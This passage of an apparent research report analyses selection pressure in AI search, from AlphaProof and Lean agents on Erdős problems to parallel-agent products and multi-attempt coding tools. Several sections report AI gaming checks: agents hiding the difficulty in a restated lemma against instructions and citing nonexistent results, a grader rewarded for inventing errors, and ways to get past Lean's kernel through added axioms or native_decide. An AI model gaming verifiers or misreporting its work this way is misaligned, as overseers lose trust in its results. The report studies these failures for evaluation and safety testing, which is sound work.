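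A tree search uses both. It begins at the theorem and follows the most promising path to a position it has not yet explored. There it samples six tactics from the network and runs them in Lean. It discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same position, and passes the network's estimate for the new position back up the path. It often samples more tactics at positions it visits frequently. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them must be proved, so the search works first on the part that looks hardest. It stops when it finds a proof or a disproof, or when it uses up its budget.

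The network learned mostly from proofs and disproofs it found itself. It was first trained on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, but further training required far more problems than people had formalized. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different translations of the same problem. AlphaProof spent about 80,000 TPU-days trying to prove or disprove these statements (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Only the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified were added to the training data.

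The search applies strong pressure at every step. If it kept the best of six tactics at each of 20 steps, the stepwise calculation for best-of-n would allow up to 19 nats in total. The network's estimate of the remaining steps is a learned score, and a search this intense will find positions that the network overrates. But the search uses the estimate only to choose where to look next, so an overrated dead end wastes computing time and never becomes a proof. AlphaCode 2, by contrast, used a learned score to choose which programs to submit.

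AlphaProof also used Lean to select among guessed answers. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, four of the five problems outside geometry asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to refute every candidate within ten minutes of search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth, which just five human contestants solved. It then proved the correct answers to all three. Another DeepMind system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Two outside mathematicians judged the proofs and gave them full marks.

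Nothing in this process selects for a readable proof. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues includes AlphaProof's solution to an integral from the 2016 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Partway through, the proof splits into two cases, depending on whether any real numbers exist. Lean accepts the proof because the split, though unnecessary, is valid.

### Training on a single problem

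AlphaProof needed more than ordinary search at the olympiad. Each problem it solved took two to three days of what DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini first writes variants of the target theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof repeats its main training process on these variants, starting from the general network. Each verified proof of a variant changes the network's weights, and AlphaProof periodically retries the target theorem until it proves it or runs out of time.

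Hubert and colleagues report solve rates for compute budgets from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem, a 360,000-fold range. The formal-imo set contains 258 past olympiad problems, none in geometry, and the Putnam test set contains 189.

| Compute per problem | formal-imo, all | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% | 27.9% |
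| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% | 56.1% |

Over the whole range, each tenfold increase in compute added about 5 percentage points in algebra and fewer than 2 in combinatorics. The budgets are averages over a benchmark. The system stopped working on a problem once it had a proof, and it trained on many targets at once, so a hard problem may have received much more compute than average.

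Test-time training goes beyond selection because it changes the distribution that the candidates come from. Best-of-n can return only what the model already produces, so if a proof has a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt, no practical number of attempts is likely to find it. Training the network on easier variants may raise that chance to one in a thousand. The union bound still holds for the trained network, but nobody can calculate the new value of p from the original model or the number of attempts.

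Training on variants of a problem at inference would be much riskier than drawing more samples if the score were faulty, because training can make a rare exploit common. AlphaProof avoids this problem because its training signal comes from Lean. Even a badly chosen variant does little damage, since any proof the network learns from it is a valid proof of some statement.

### Lean agents on open problems

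By 2026 general-purpose language models could write Lean well enough to do much of this without a special network. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a set of agents that Google DeepMind built around Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepMind tested it on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,200 of these problems on a website, and volunteers had translated some of them into Lean. DeepMind ran its most elaborate agent on all 353 Lean statements available in early February 2026, and it proved nine.

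In the simplest agent, Gemini edits a Lean file, Lean returns any error messages, and the loop repeats. At the end of each session, or episode, Gemini records lessons from it in a comment in the file, and the next episode starts from there. Several copies of the agent run in parallel without communicating, and all stop when one finds a proof.

The elaborate agent runs ten such workers, which share a database of unfinished proofs and can each call AlphaProof up to five times per episode to fill gaps. Lean can't measure which of two unfinished proofs is closer to completion, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks them, seven at a time, for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The rankings are converted to Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the workers continue only from proofs among the 64 with the highest ratings. An unsuccessful search ended after 3,000 episodes, each with up to 90 edits. A learned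 judge therefore applies a good deal of pressure during the search, as AlphaProof's network does, but a finished proof must still pass Lean's check.

Tsoukalas and colleagues took a sample of problems where the agent had failed and read the unfinished proofs that the judge had rated highest. Many had moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though the workers' instructions prohibited this. Others relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results in the literature but that did not exist. Every proof in this sample was incomplete, so some gap was inevitable, but a system that returned the highest-rated text would have given these proofs to a user.

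A successful proof cost a few hundred dollars in computation. That figure excludes the cost of the 344 statements on which the agent failed. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof. The actual total may well have been higher, because the failed searches ran to the full 3,000 episodes.

DeepMind then ran the simple agent on the nine solved statements, and it proved all of them. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. The comparison covered only statements that the elaborate agent had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the simple one would have solved any of the rest. The strength of the model mattered more than the number of attempts. Smaller Gemini models in the same loop produced no proofs in 100 attempts per problem, and AlphaProof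 on its own produced none either.

An exact verifier can still reject good work. *h1* (2026) tested another agent, also with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six of the Erdős statements. Lean timed out on all 16 attempts at one statement that DeepMind's agents had proved, and the attempts counted as failures. A model may also find a correct argument that depends on results missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of known mathematics, and be unable to formalize those results within its budget.

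DeepMind's agents solved 2.5% of the problems that volunteers happened to have formalized. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models solved none.

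Such accounting is unusual. Adamczewski and Bloom wrote their benchmark partly in response to a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that developers often leave out the number of attempts and the computation behind a result, and announce successes but not failures. The successes they list from that year include OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, its ten further results in August, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge found in July using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A proof is valid however many attempts it took, but without a count of them, outsiders can't tell how much selection lay behind it or how often the same system would succeed on the next problem.

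### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, warns that proving an encoded or weakened version of a conjecture does not by itself settle the conjecture.

Misstatements are common. Just before the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind's translation system produced a correct Lean statement for 60% of a set of olympiad problems, but for only a third of the combinatorics problems. Human translators make mistakes too. Hubert and colleagues had to correct statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems. Some were false as written, and others had contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the latter without doing any of the intended mathematics.

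Several of the 2026 results on open problems had the same trouble. Erdős problem 125 is about whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive density. The set contains every sum of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The density of a set usually means the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to it, but for some sets this limit doesn't exist. DeepMind's agent proved a result using that definition, and the experts who reviewed it saw that the question was ambiguous. They restated it using lower density, which is the smallest value that the share keeps coming close to as N grows, and the agent solved that version too.

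The answer to the first part of Problem 741 depends on such a choice. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved it under the usual definition of density and proved it under another, upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. They also re-examined all nine of DeepMind's proofs, which concern seven problems, and count four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the agent had proved only a variant of one and two of the three parts of another.

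In a separate project, the agent solved a real-valued version of problem 57 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Green explained that the question was about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended conjecture. DeepMind's researchers stated the counterexample in Lean, and the agent proved that it worked.

None of these cases required a deliberate search for loopholes. A system that attempts many statements will prove the easy ones first, and a mistake in translation often makes a statement easy. Suppose 2% of the statements in a collection have mistakes that make them easy, and a system proves all of those and 2% of the rest. About half of its proofs are then of the wrong theorem. If a better system proves 20% of the rest, the share drops to about 9%. This is selection among problems, so the number of attempts at any one problem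 does not measure it.

It also takes fairly little work to guard against. Experts need to read a statement only once, however many attempts follow, and DeepMind's team reviewed the Erdős statements only after the agent had proved them. For a larger run on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), Gemini translated the conjectures into formal statements, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. People then checked the conjectures it had proved and found 44, out of 492 attempted, that were correctly stated and had not been proved before.

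Axioms are a second kind of loophole. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including one that states the theorem to be proved, and `sorry` works by adding one. AlphaProof's search environment contains a private axiom of this sort, which it uses to set some goals aside while it works on others. DeepMind therefore does a final check of each complete proof in the ordinary version of Lean to confirm that it depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Nexus runs a similar check at the end of every episode, and if an unfinished proof fails, the simple agent goes back to the previous version.

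Lean files can also run code while Lean processes them, which gives an agent ways around the kernel. A file can switch off the kernel's check, or redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivial. One tactic, native_decide, relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel, and people know how to make it accept false statements. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a checker that Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating. It processes the submission in a sealed environment, compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, and has the kernel recheck the entire proof. The result then depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment being free of serious bugs. An agent could exploit a flaw in any of them, and a longer search would be more likely to find one.

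### Proofs judged by a trained verifier

Most mathematicians and many AI systems don't write in Lean. Some projects search in ordinary mathematical language and use Lean at the end. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, used a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a formal proof in January 2026. This was the first recognized case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes the 8,513-line Lean formalization of a research paper whose main case came from Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that reasons in ordinary language. When projects work this way, Lean checks one finished proof that a less exact method has chosen from among the drafts.

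*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) gives unusually full figures for a search that never uses Lean. The Chinese company DeepSeek used mathematicians' grades to train a model to score written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if slightly flawed and 0 if wrong. During training, this grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while citing errors that didn't exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the errors were real. It then used the grader as the reward model for training a model to write proofs, and the final model could both write and grade them.

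For hard problems, the search starts with 64 proofs, and the model checks each one 64 times. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the best average grades and pairs each with eight of its reviews, favoring those that found faults. The model writes a new proof from each pair, which makes 512 per round. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. A single problem can therefore involve more than 8,000 proofs and, if every one gets 64 checks, more than 500,000 reviews. These counts don't convert into nats, because each round builds on the last.

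The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs that the model had rated highest, so these scores do not rest on the model's own ratings. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its work. The learned verifier thus remained reliable under a long search, at least on the 24 contest problems in these experiments. Shao and colleagues also found that the model could pick the better of its own proofs on a set of 31 olympiad problems, but this is weaker evidence because their own verifier graded those proofs.

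Repeated checks filter out careless errors much better than errors the verifier tends to miss. If the verifier misses a certain flaw 90% of the time and its checks are independent, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 checks about once in 850 tries. Among 8,000 such proofs, at least one would almost certainly pass. A flaw that the verifier misses 99% of the time survives all 64 checks more than half the time, so a proof containing it could pass with almost no search. On an open problem, only an expert reader or a formal proof could then reveal the mistake.

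## Parallel reasoning in paid products

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can pay for settings that run several lines of reasoning on one request. These settings operate on a much smaller scale than DeepSeek's search through thousands of proofs. The numbers of parallel lines that companies have published are usually 4 or 16. Many of the settings use agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Sixteen agents can write 16 alternative answers or read 16 different documents for a single answer, so the count alone doesn't determine how much selection takes place.

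### Choosing, merging and dividing the work

Suppose a programmer asks for a review of a code change, and the system starts three agents. The system might have each agent review the whole change, then return the review that a judge model rates highest. This is best-of-3, and it applies at most 0.43 nats of selection pressure.

The system might instead merge the reviews. Each agent again reviews the whole change, but another model reads all three reviews and writes a fourth. The new review can combine points from all of them and leave out a claim that appears in only one. The best-of-n formulas don't apply to merged text.

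In a sample request from OpenAI's developer guide *Multi-agent*, agents divide the work of reviewing code. One checks whether the code is correct, another looks for security problems and a third looks for missing tests. A main agent then reconciles duplicate or conflicting findings and lists them in order of priority. Because only one agent reports on security, the main agent has no competing security reports to choose from, and the selection pressure may be close to zero.

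Real systems mix these designs. When the main agent resolves a conflict between two findings, it is doing a small amount of selection. OpenAI's guide also recommends using several agents to explore separate approaches to one problem. If three agents each try a different way to fix the same bug and the programmer gets only one of the fixes, the agents are competing.

### OpenAI's ultra setting

OpenAI introduced a setting named ultra in July 2026. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), it coordinates four agents in parallel by default. Another setting, max, gives the model more time to reason, check its work and revise. OpenAI compared ultra with a single agent on three tests:

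| Test | One agent | Ultra (four agents) | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating flaws in software) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

These gains are modest. If ultra had made four full attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, with independent failures and a perfect selector, it would have failed about once in 6,400 tasks. But attempts at the same hard task tend to fail together, so no real system would come close to that. The scores are therefore compatible with any of the designs.

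A month later, OpenAI described the design in *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). A primary agent delegates tasks to subagents, which pursue their own objectives in parallel, and then combines their output. The guide confirms that ultra in ChatGPT works this way. Ultra mainly divides work and merges the results, so treating it as best-of-4 would overstate its selection pressure.

Ultra's speed is consistent with agents splitting a job. OpenAI found that adding agents produced better results in less time on all three tests, including runs with 16 agents on two of them. Agents that split a job can finish sooner, whereas a system that compares four complete answers usually has to wait for the slowest. Speed is only supporting evidence, though, because four quick attempts can sometimes beat one long one.

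The number of agents can also differ from four. The developer version runs up to three subagents at a time by default, or four agents counting the main one. Developers can raise that limit, and OpenAI sets no maximum. The limit applies only to subagents working at the same time. The main agent can start new ones as others finish, and subagents can start their own, so a long run may involve dozens. On a simple request, the main agent may start none.

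Most of the uses OpenAI recommends involve separate pieces of work, such as exploring different parts of a large codebase. It advises using a single agent when each step depends on the one before. In another sample request from OpenAI, two subagents each read the notes for a different software release, so neither report could replace the other, and the system combines their findings into one summary.

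Pro and Enterprise customers can use ultra in ChatGPT Work, which produces documents and other finished work. In the coding tool Codex, it is available on the cheaper Plus plan and above. Developers can build a similar system and pay by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, cost $30 per million output tokens at launch. If four agents each wrote 10,000 tokens, their output would cost $1.20, compared with 30 cents for one. Four agents that divide a job well may cost much less than four that each attempt the whole job, because each should write less.

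### Pro models and their prices

OpenAI's Pro models are harder to classify. The GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning that the system does extra computation along several lines at once during inference. The number of lines and the way the system combines them are unknown. OpenAI also offers a Pro version of GPT-5.6 Sol to Pro and Enterprise subscribers, but the launch announcement doesn't give the number of lines either.

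Prices give a rough indication of how many lines of reasoning a product runs in parallel. The blog bayesiansapien (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 Pro at $180, six times as much. If the entire premium paid for extra lines of equal length, Pro would run six lines, and best-of-6 applies at most 0.96 nats of selection pressure. The news site TestingCatalog lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 12 times the price of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, GPT-5.2 Pro would run 12 lines and apply at most 1.57 nats.

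This inference is weak. According to bayesiansapien, the ratio fell from 12 to 6 because GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 while the price of the Pro version stayed the same. The drop therefore isn't evidence that Pro halved its number of lines. Pro may also reason for longer on each line, so fewer than six lines would account for the price. And if OpenAI bills for the tokens in every line, the price per token doesn't limit the number of lines.

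OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. It recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The number of agents that either model runs in parallel is unknown. Output costs $40 per million tokens for Astra and $10 for Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), but these are the ordinary prices of two different models, so we can't infer anything about parallel reasoning from the difference.

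The product names add to the confusion. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 is available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, while the regular chat keeps its existing models. Pro is also the name of a subscription, with versions at $100, $200 and $500. Subscribers get various models, many of which may answer with a single line of reasoning. Ultrafast, which OpenAI includes in the more expensive Pro plans, is a speed tier and is unrelated to the number of agents.

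### Grok's 4 and 16 agents

The company that launched the Grok models as xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation. According to its guide *Multi Agent*, updated in November 2026, developers can run Grok 4.20 with either 4 or 16 agents. In some programming interfaces, the effort setting controls the number of agents. Low or medium effort starts 4, and high or extra-high effort starts 16. With most models, a higher effort setting lengthens the reasoning instead.

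The agents discuss the request, and a leader agent writes the final answer from their discussion. This is merging, with some division of labor. Agents specialize in tasks such as searching the web or analyzing data, but each also contributes its own view. They can also work without tools. On a short factual question, such as how two internet protocols differ, the agents have little work to divide, and their contributions are probably closer to competing drafts of the same answer.

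SpaceXSI bills for every agent's tokens and tool calls. The site LLM Reference lists the output price as $2.50 per million tokens. If each agent wrote 10,000 tokens, the output would cost 10 cents with 4 agents and 40 cents with 16, before input and tool fees.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leader's answer in SpaceXSI's product repeats one agent's draft or combines several. By default, SpaceXSI returns only the leader's answer and tool calls, and developers who request the rest receive it in encrypted form. OpenAI's sample code for its own multi-agent feature records each subagent's text separately, so a developer could compare that text with the final answer.

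Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, reports that the consumer version of Grok uses four agents per query by default and up to 16 in Heavy, its high-effort mode. These numbers match the ones for developers. If the report is right, Grok is unusual in running parallel agents without the user having to select a special mode.

In this account, the agents split the work, analyze it independently, then review one another's findings and drop any claim they can't jointly support. Tech Jack Solutions gives a hallucination rate (how often the system states false information) of about 4.2%, compared with 12% for a similar single model. If four agents each made errors 12% of the time, independently, and a false claim survived only when all four made it, the rate would be about 0.02%, roughly 200 times lower than the reported rate. Agents built on the same model probably share many of their mistakes,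 and agents that split the work may not check all of one another's claims.

### Gemini Deep Think and Claude Code

Google's Deep Think is a setting for difficult problems, and the number of lines of reasoning it runs in parallel is unknown. In the version that entered the 2025 programming finals, agents built on one another's attempts, which suggests that the system merged them. The research group Epoch AI tested the lighter subscriber version on mathematics for Google (*Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*). Epoch AI used the Gemini app because Google offered no interface for developers.

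Google measured the subscriber version of Deep Think at 61% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the laboratory version at 83%. Epoch AI gave the subscriber version two problems from the 2024 olympiad, ten times each, and it solved neither. On the first, it answered 1 in nine attempts, but the correct answer was 2. On the second, it gave the correct answer, 3, in four attempts, but always with invalid reasoning, and it answered 2,022 in another four.

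The mistakes in these answers remained after the system had combined its parallel lines of reasoning, as one would expect when the lines share an error. If each line gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all four lines in a group would agree on it in 66% of runs, leaving no sign of the error for a vote or a merging model to detect. A selector that compared only final answers would also have accepted the four correct answers with invalid reasoning.

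Parallel reasoning did not reliably screen out invented sources either. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight research problems for Epoch AI. On six of them, Deep Think cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the results attributed to it. GPT-5 Pro, another parallel system, did substantially better in this respect on the same problems.

Google's latest model for subscribers is Gemini 4 Carbon, which became available in the Gemini app in November 2026. It requires the Google AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). The plan is unrelated to OpenAI's Ultra setting. It is unknown how many parallel lines of reasoning a current version of Deep Think would run on top of such a model.

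Anthropic's nearest equivalent to ultra is a feature of its coding tool, Claude Code, released as a research preview. TeamDay's *GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 Release Analysis* describes it as a lead agent that breaks a task into parts, assigns them to teammates that work in parallel, and combines the results. This is again division of labor, and the number of teammates is unknown.

In the table, "disclosed" marks information a company has stated about its own product, and "inferred" marks information based on secondary reports or indirect evidence.

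| Setting | Agents or lines | How the system combines them | Access or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ultra (GPT-5.6) | 4 by default (disclosed) | Divides the work, then merges (disclosed) | Pro and Enterprise in ChatGPT Work; Plus and above in Codex |
| OpenAI multi-agent interface (GPT-5.6) | 4 at a time by default, no fixed limit (disclosed) | Divides the work, then merges (disclosed) | Developers, at the usual price per token |
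| GPT-5.5 Pro | Unknown; the price weakly suggests 6 | Unknown | $180 per million output tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Unknown | Unknown | Pro and Enterprise subscribers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unknown | Unknown | Paid ChatGPT plans and developers |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 4 or 16 (disclosed) | Leader merges, with some division of work (disclosed) | $2.50 per million output tokens, for all agents |
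| Grok for consumers | 4, or up to 16 in Heavy (inferred) | Divides the work, then reviews and merges (inferred) | Heavy is a separate high-effort mode |
| Gemini Deep Think | Unknown | Probably merges (inferred) | Sold to subscribers in the Gemini app |
| Claude Code agent teams | Unknown | Divides the work, then merges (inferred) | Research preview |

### The limit for 4 or 16 rivals

Most of this evidence suggests that these systems don't have every agent write a complete answer and then return the one with the highest score. If they did, the best-of-n limits would apply, which are 0.64 nats with 4 agents and 1.84 nats with 16. No output could become more than 4 times as likely as before with 4 agents, or 16 times with 16.

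This pressure is mild compared with that in the laboratory systems. AlphaCode 2's example tests alone applied 3.0 nats at their average pass rate. The pressure in a product would probably be weaker still, because agents that share a model, a prompt and a discussion produce similar work. If shared factors caused half the variance in their scores, the winner's expected lead would shrink from 1.03 to 0.73 standard deviations with 4 agents and from 1.77 to 1.25 with 16.

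A system could exceed these limits without changing its advertised number of agents. With OpenAI's default of three subagents at a time, a main agent could collect 30 rival attempts over a long run, and returning the best one would apply up to 2.43 nats. If a system divides a task and selects among rival versions of each part, the selection pressure adds up across the parts, as it does in stepwise selection. For example, keeping the best of four versions of each of three independent parts would apply up to 1.9 nats in total.

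These limits don't cover feedback or merging, and the products use both. A main agent in OpenAI's system can read a subagent's work and send that subagent a follow-up task, and Grok's agents respond to one another. For these products, 0.64 and 1.84 nats are useful for comparison, but they aren't guaranteed limits for the final text.

### Safety tests and Pro models

OpenAI did most of its safety testing for GPT-5.5 on the ordinary version. Its system card calls those results "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because both versions use the same model. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

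The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the system card in *GPT 5.5*. He finds it acceptable in most cases to judge Pro by tests of the ordinary model, but remains suspicious about some. He points out that Pro uses vastly more computation than the ordinary model. Pro customers receive the output of the whole system, including whatever chooses between or merges its parallel lines of reasoning, which tests of the ordinary model leave out.

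OpenAI's approach has a reasonable defense. Every line of reasoning in Pro comes from a model with the same training, including its training to refuse harmful requests, so choosing among them can't produce an answer that the model would never give. A determined user could also get much of the same effect by sending a request to the ordinary model several times and keeping the best reply.

If testers send 1,000 harmful requests to the ordinary model and it refuses them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it complies with fewer than 0.3% of such requests. If Pro returned one of 4 candidates from that model unchanged, the union bound would put its rate below 1.2%, and with 16 candidates, below 4.8%. A result that is good enough for the ordinary model might therefore not be good enough for Pro, depending on how serious the harm is. Outsiders can't make this correction for the real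 product, because they don't know the number of candidates.

To guarantee a rate below 0.3% for a version with 16 candidates, testers would need about 16,000 refusals in a row from the ordinary model. They could get the same guarantee from 1,000 refusals in a row by Pro itself. Each test of Pro would generate 16 candidates, so the two methods would take roughly the same computation. Using the ordinary model as a proxy saves computation only if testers assume something about the selector, such as that it doesn't prefer harmful answers to refusals.

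That assumption may well be true. A selector that ranks refusals above harmful answers would make Pro safer than the ordinary model, since a harmful answer would get through only if every line of reasoning produced one. However, a selector that ranks detailed, helpful answers highest might pick the one line that complied. The defense therefore depends mostly on the selector, which is the part OpenAI has disclosed least about.

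The case for separate tests is stronger for dangerous abilities, because a good selector is meant to raise the success rate. Suppose the ordinary model completes a difficult step in a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. The union bound caps the success rate at 20% with 4 candidates and 80% with 16. If the attempts were independent and the selector always recognized a success, the actual rates would be 18.5% and 56%. Attackers often have such a selector, since they can run an exploit to see whether it works. They could also use this check on repeated attempts by the ordinary model, so a thorough test of that model should allow for repeated attempts even if OpenAI never sold a Pro version.

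OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that the real effects vary. Using four agents raised the score on SEC-Bench Pro by 3.1 points, far less than the bound would allow. Raising the time limit from two hours to six increased the same model's success rate from 24.9% to 33.7% on ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, in which agents try to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, so they measure the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

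If Pro merges its lines of reasoning or spends longer on each, the union bound doesn't apply. The ordinary model's results might still be a good guide to Pro's, but only tests of Pro could show that.

Agents that act on the world can also do harm before the system has an answer to select. If a subagent deletes an important file, the file is gone even if the main agent ignores the subagent's report. If each of 16 agents has a 0.1% chance of taking such an action, the chance that at least one does is up to 1.6%, however the system selects its answer. Dividing the work may reduce each agent's risk, because each has less to do. To estimate that risk, testers would have to study agents given a subagent's instructions, which may cover only a small part of the task and explain little of its purpose.

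## Several attempts at one coding task

Coding tools let ordinary customers openly request competing candidates. OpenAI's ultra setting mostly divides a job among agents, but several tools can give the whole job to each of several agents and let the user keep one result. Each agent reads files, edits them and runs commands in its own copy of the user's codebase. The candidate it produces is a patch, a set of changes that the user can accept or discard.

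### How many attempts, and who chooses

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the option is `--attempts`. OpenAI's *Command line options* gives its range as 1 to 4 and its default as 1. It works only for tasks that run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI calls the feature best-of-N, but the user chooses among the attempts. In the launch post, quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invites users to explore several solutions and "pick the best approach".

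Jules, Google's coding agent, has a similar `--parallel` option, with a maximum of 5 according to Google's *New Jules Tools CLI Updates* (2025). GitHub users can assign the same task to agents from different companies. GitHub's *Pick your agent* (2026) names Copilot, Claude and Codex as options.

Version 2.0 of the code editor Cursor, from October 2025, could run up to eight agents on one prompt, and users compared the results themselves. Version 2.2 added a judge model that recommends one patch, with an explanation, once all the agents finish. A Cursor employee wrote on the company's forum that the judge checks each solution's logic against the codebase but doesn't specifically optimize for code size, style, architecture or cost.

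In 2026 Cursor replaced most of this machinery with written instructions to a model. *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill* (Gomes, 2026) describes how a parent agent starts one subagent for each model the user lists, waits for them all to finish, and then compares and perhaps grades their patches. In a demonstration, five models attempted the same task. The user still picks the winning patch, but can also ask the parent agent to combine parts of two patches.

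In Anthropic's Claude Code, a model can choose among the attempts. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes a "tournament" in which several agents attempt one task and a judging agent compares their results in pairs until one is left. *xAI Enters the Coding Agent Race with Grok Build* reports that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, runs up to eight agents in parallel and has an Arena Mode that ranks their outputs before the developer sees them. However, Arena Mode may not have been released, because it isn't among the product-page features that Digital Applied (2026) lists.

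| Tool | Default attempts | Maximum | Selector | Best-of-n limit at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | 1 | 4 | The user | 0.64 nats |
| Jules | Not stated | 5 | The user | 0.81 nats |
| Cursor 2.0 and 2.2 | Not stated | 8 | The user, from 2.2 with a judge's advice | 1.20 nats |
| Cursor's current `/best-of-n` | One per model listed | Not stated | The user, with a parent agent's advice | – |
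| Claude Code tournament | Not stated | Not stated | A judging agent | – |
| Grok Build | Not stated | 8 | Arena Mode's ranking (unconfirmed) | 1.20 nats |

These limits are low, and they assume that all candidates come from one model. When each comes from a different model, the natural baseline is a random pick among the models. With five models, the divergence from that baseline reaches its maximum of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, only if the same model always wins. Even then, selection poses little danger because the user gets an ordinary single sample from that model.

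Probably few users see even this much selection. Gomes says that Cursor's parallel checkouts serve an advanced subset of its users, but gives no adoption rate. Codex makes one attempt unless the user asks for more.

### The loop inside one attempt

A single attempt already involves selection. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex, with reinforcement learning so that it "iteratively runs tests until passing results are achieved". OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a loop in which the system calls the model, carries out the edits and commands in its output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. The manual advises users to state what must be true before the task is done, such as the tests passing.

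The agent may go through several versions, much as a reasoning model discards drafts during a programming contest. The user still sees one patch, and the settings show one attempt.

Agents often finish with passing tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reran agents' own test commands on 2,945 finished patches, and 2,495 (85%) passed twice in a row. All 2,945 patches had solved their benchmark tasks, so the figure may be lower for agents' work in general.

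The number of test runs in a typical task is unknown, so the figures here are only illustrative. If every revision were a fresh attempt with the same chance of passing, an agent that needed k test runs on average would have a pass rate of 1/k, and the loop would apply ln k nats of selection pressure. Five runs would give 1.6 nats and twenty would give 3.0. On this assumption, an agent that averages five test runs applies more selection pressure in one visible attempt than a perfectly consistent judge does when choosing among eight attempts.

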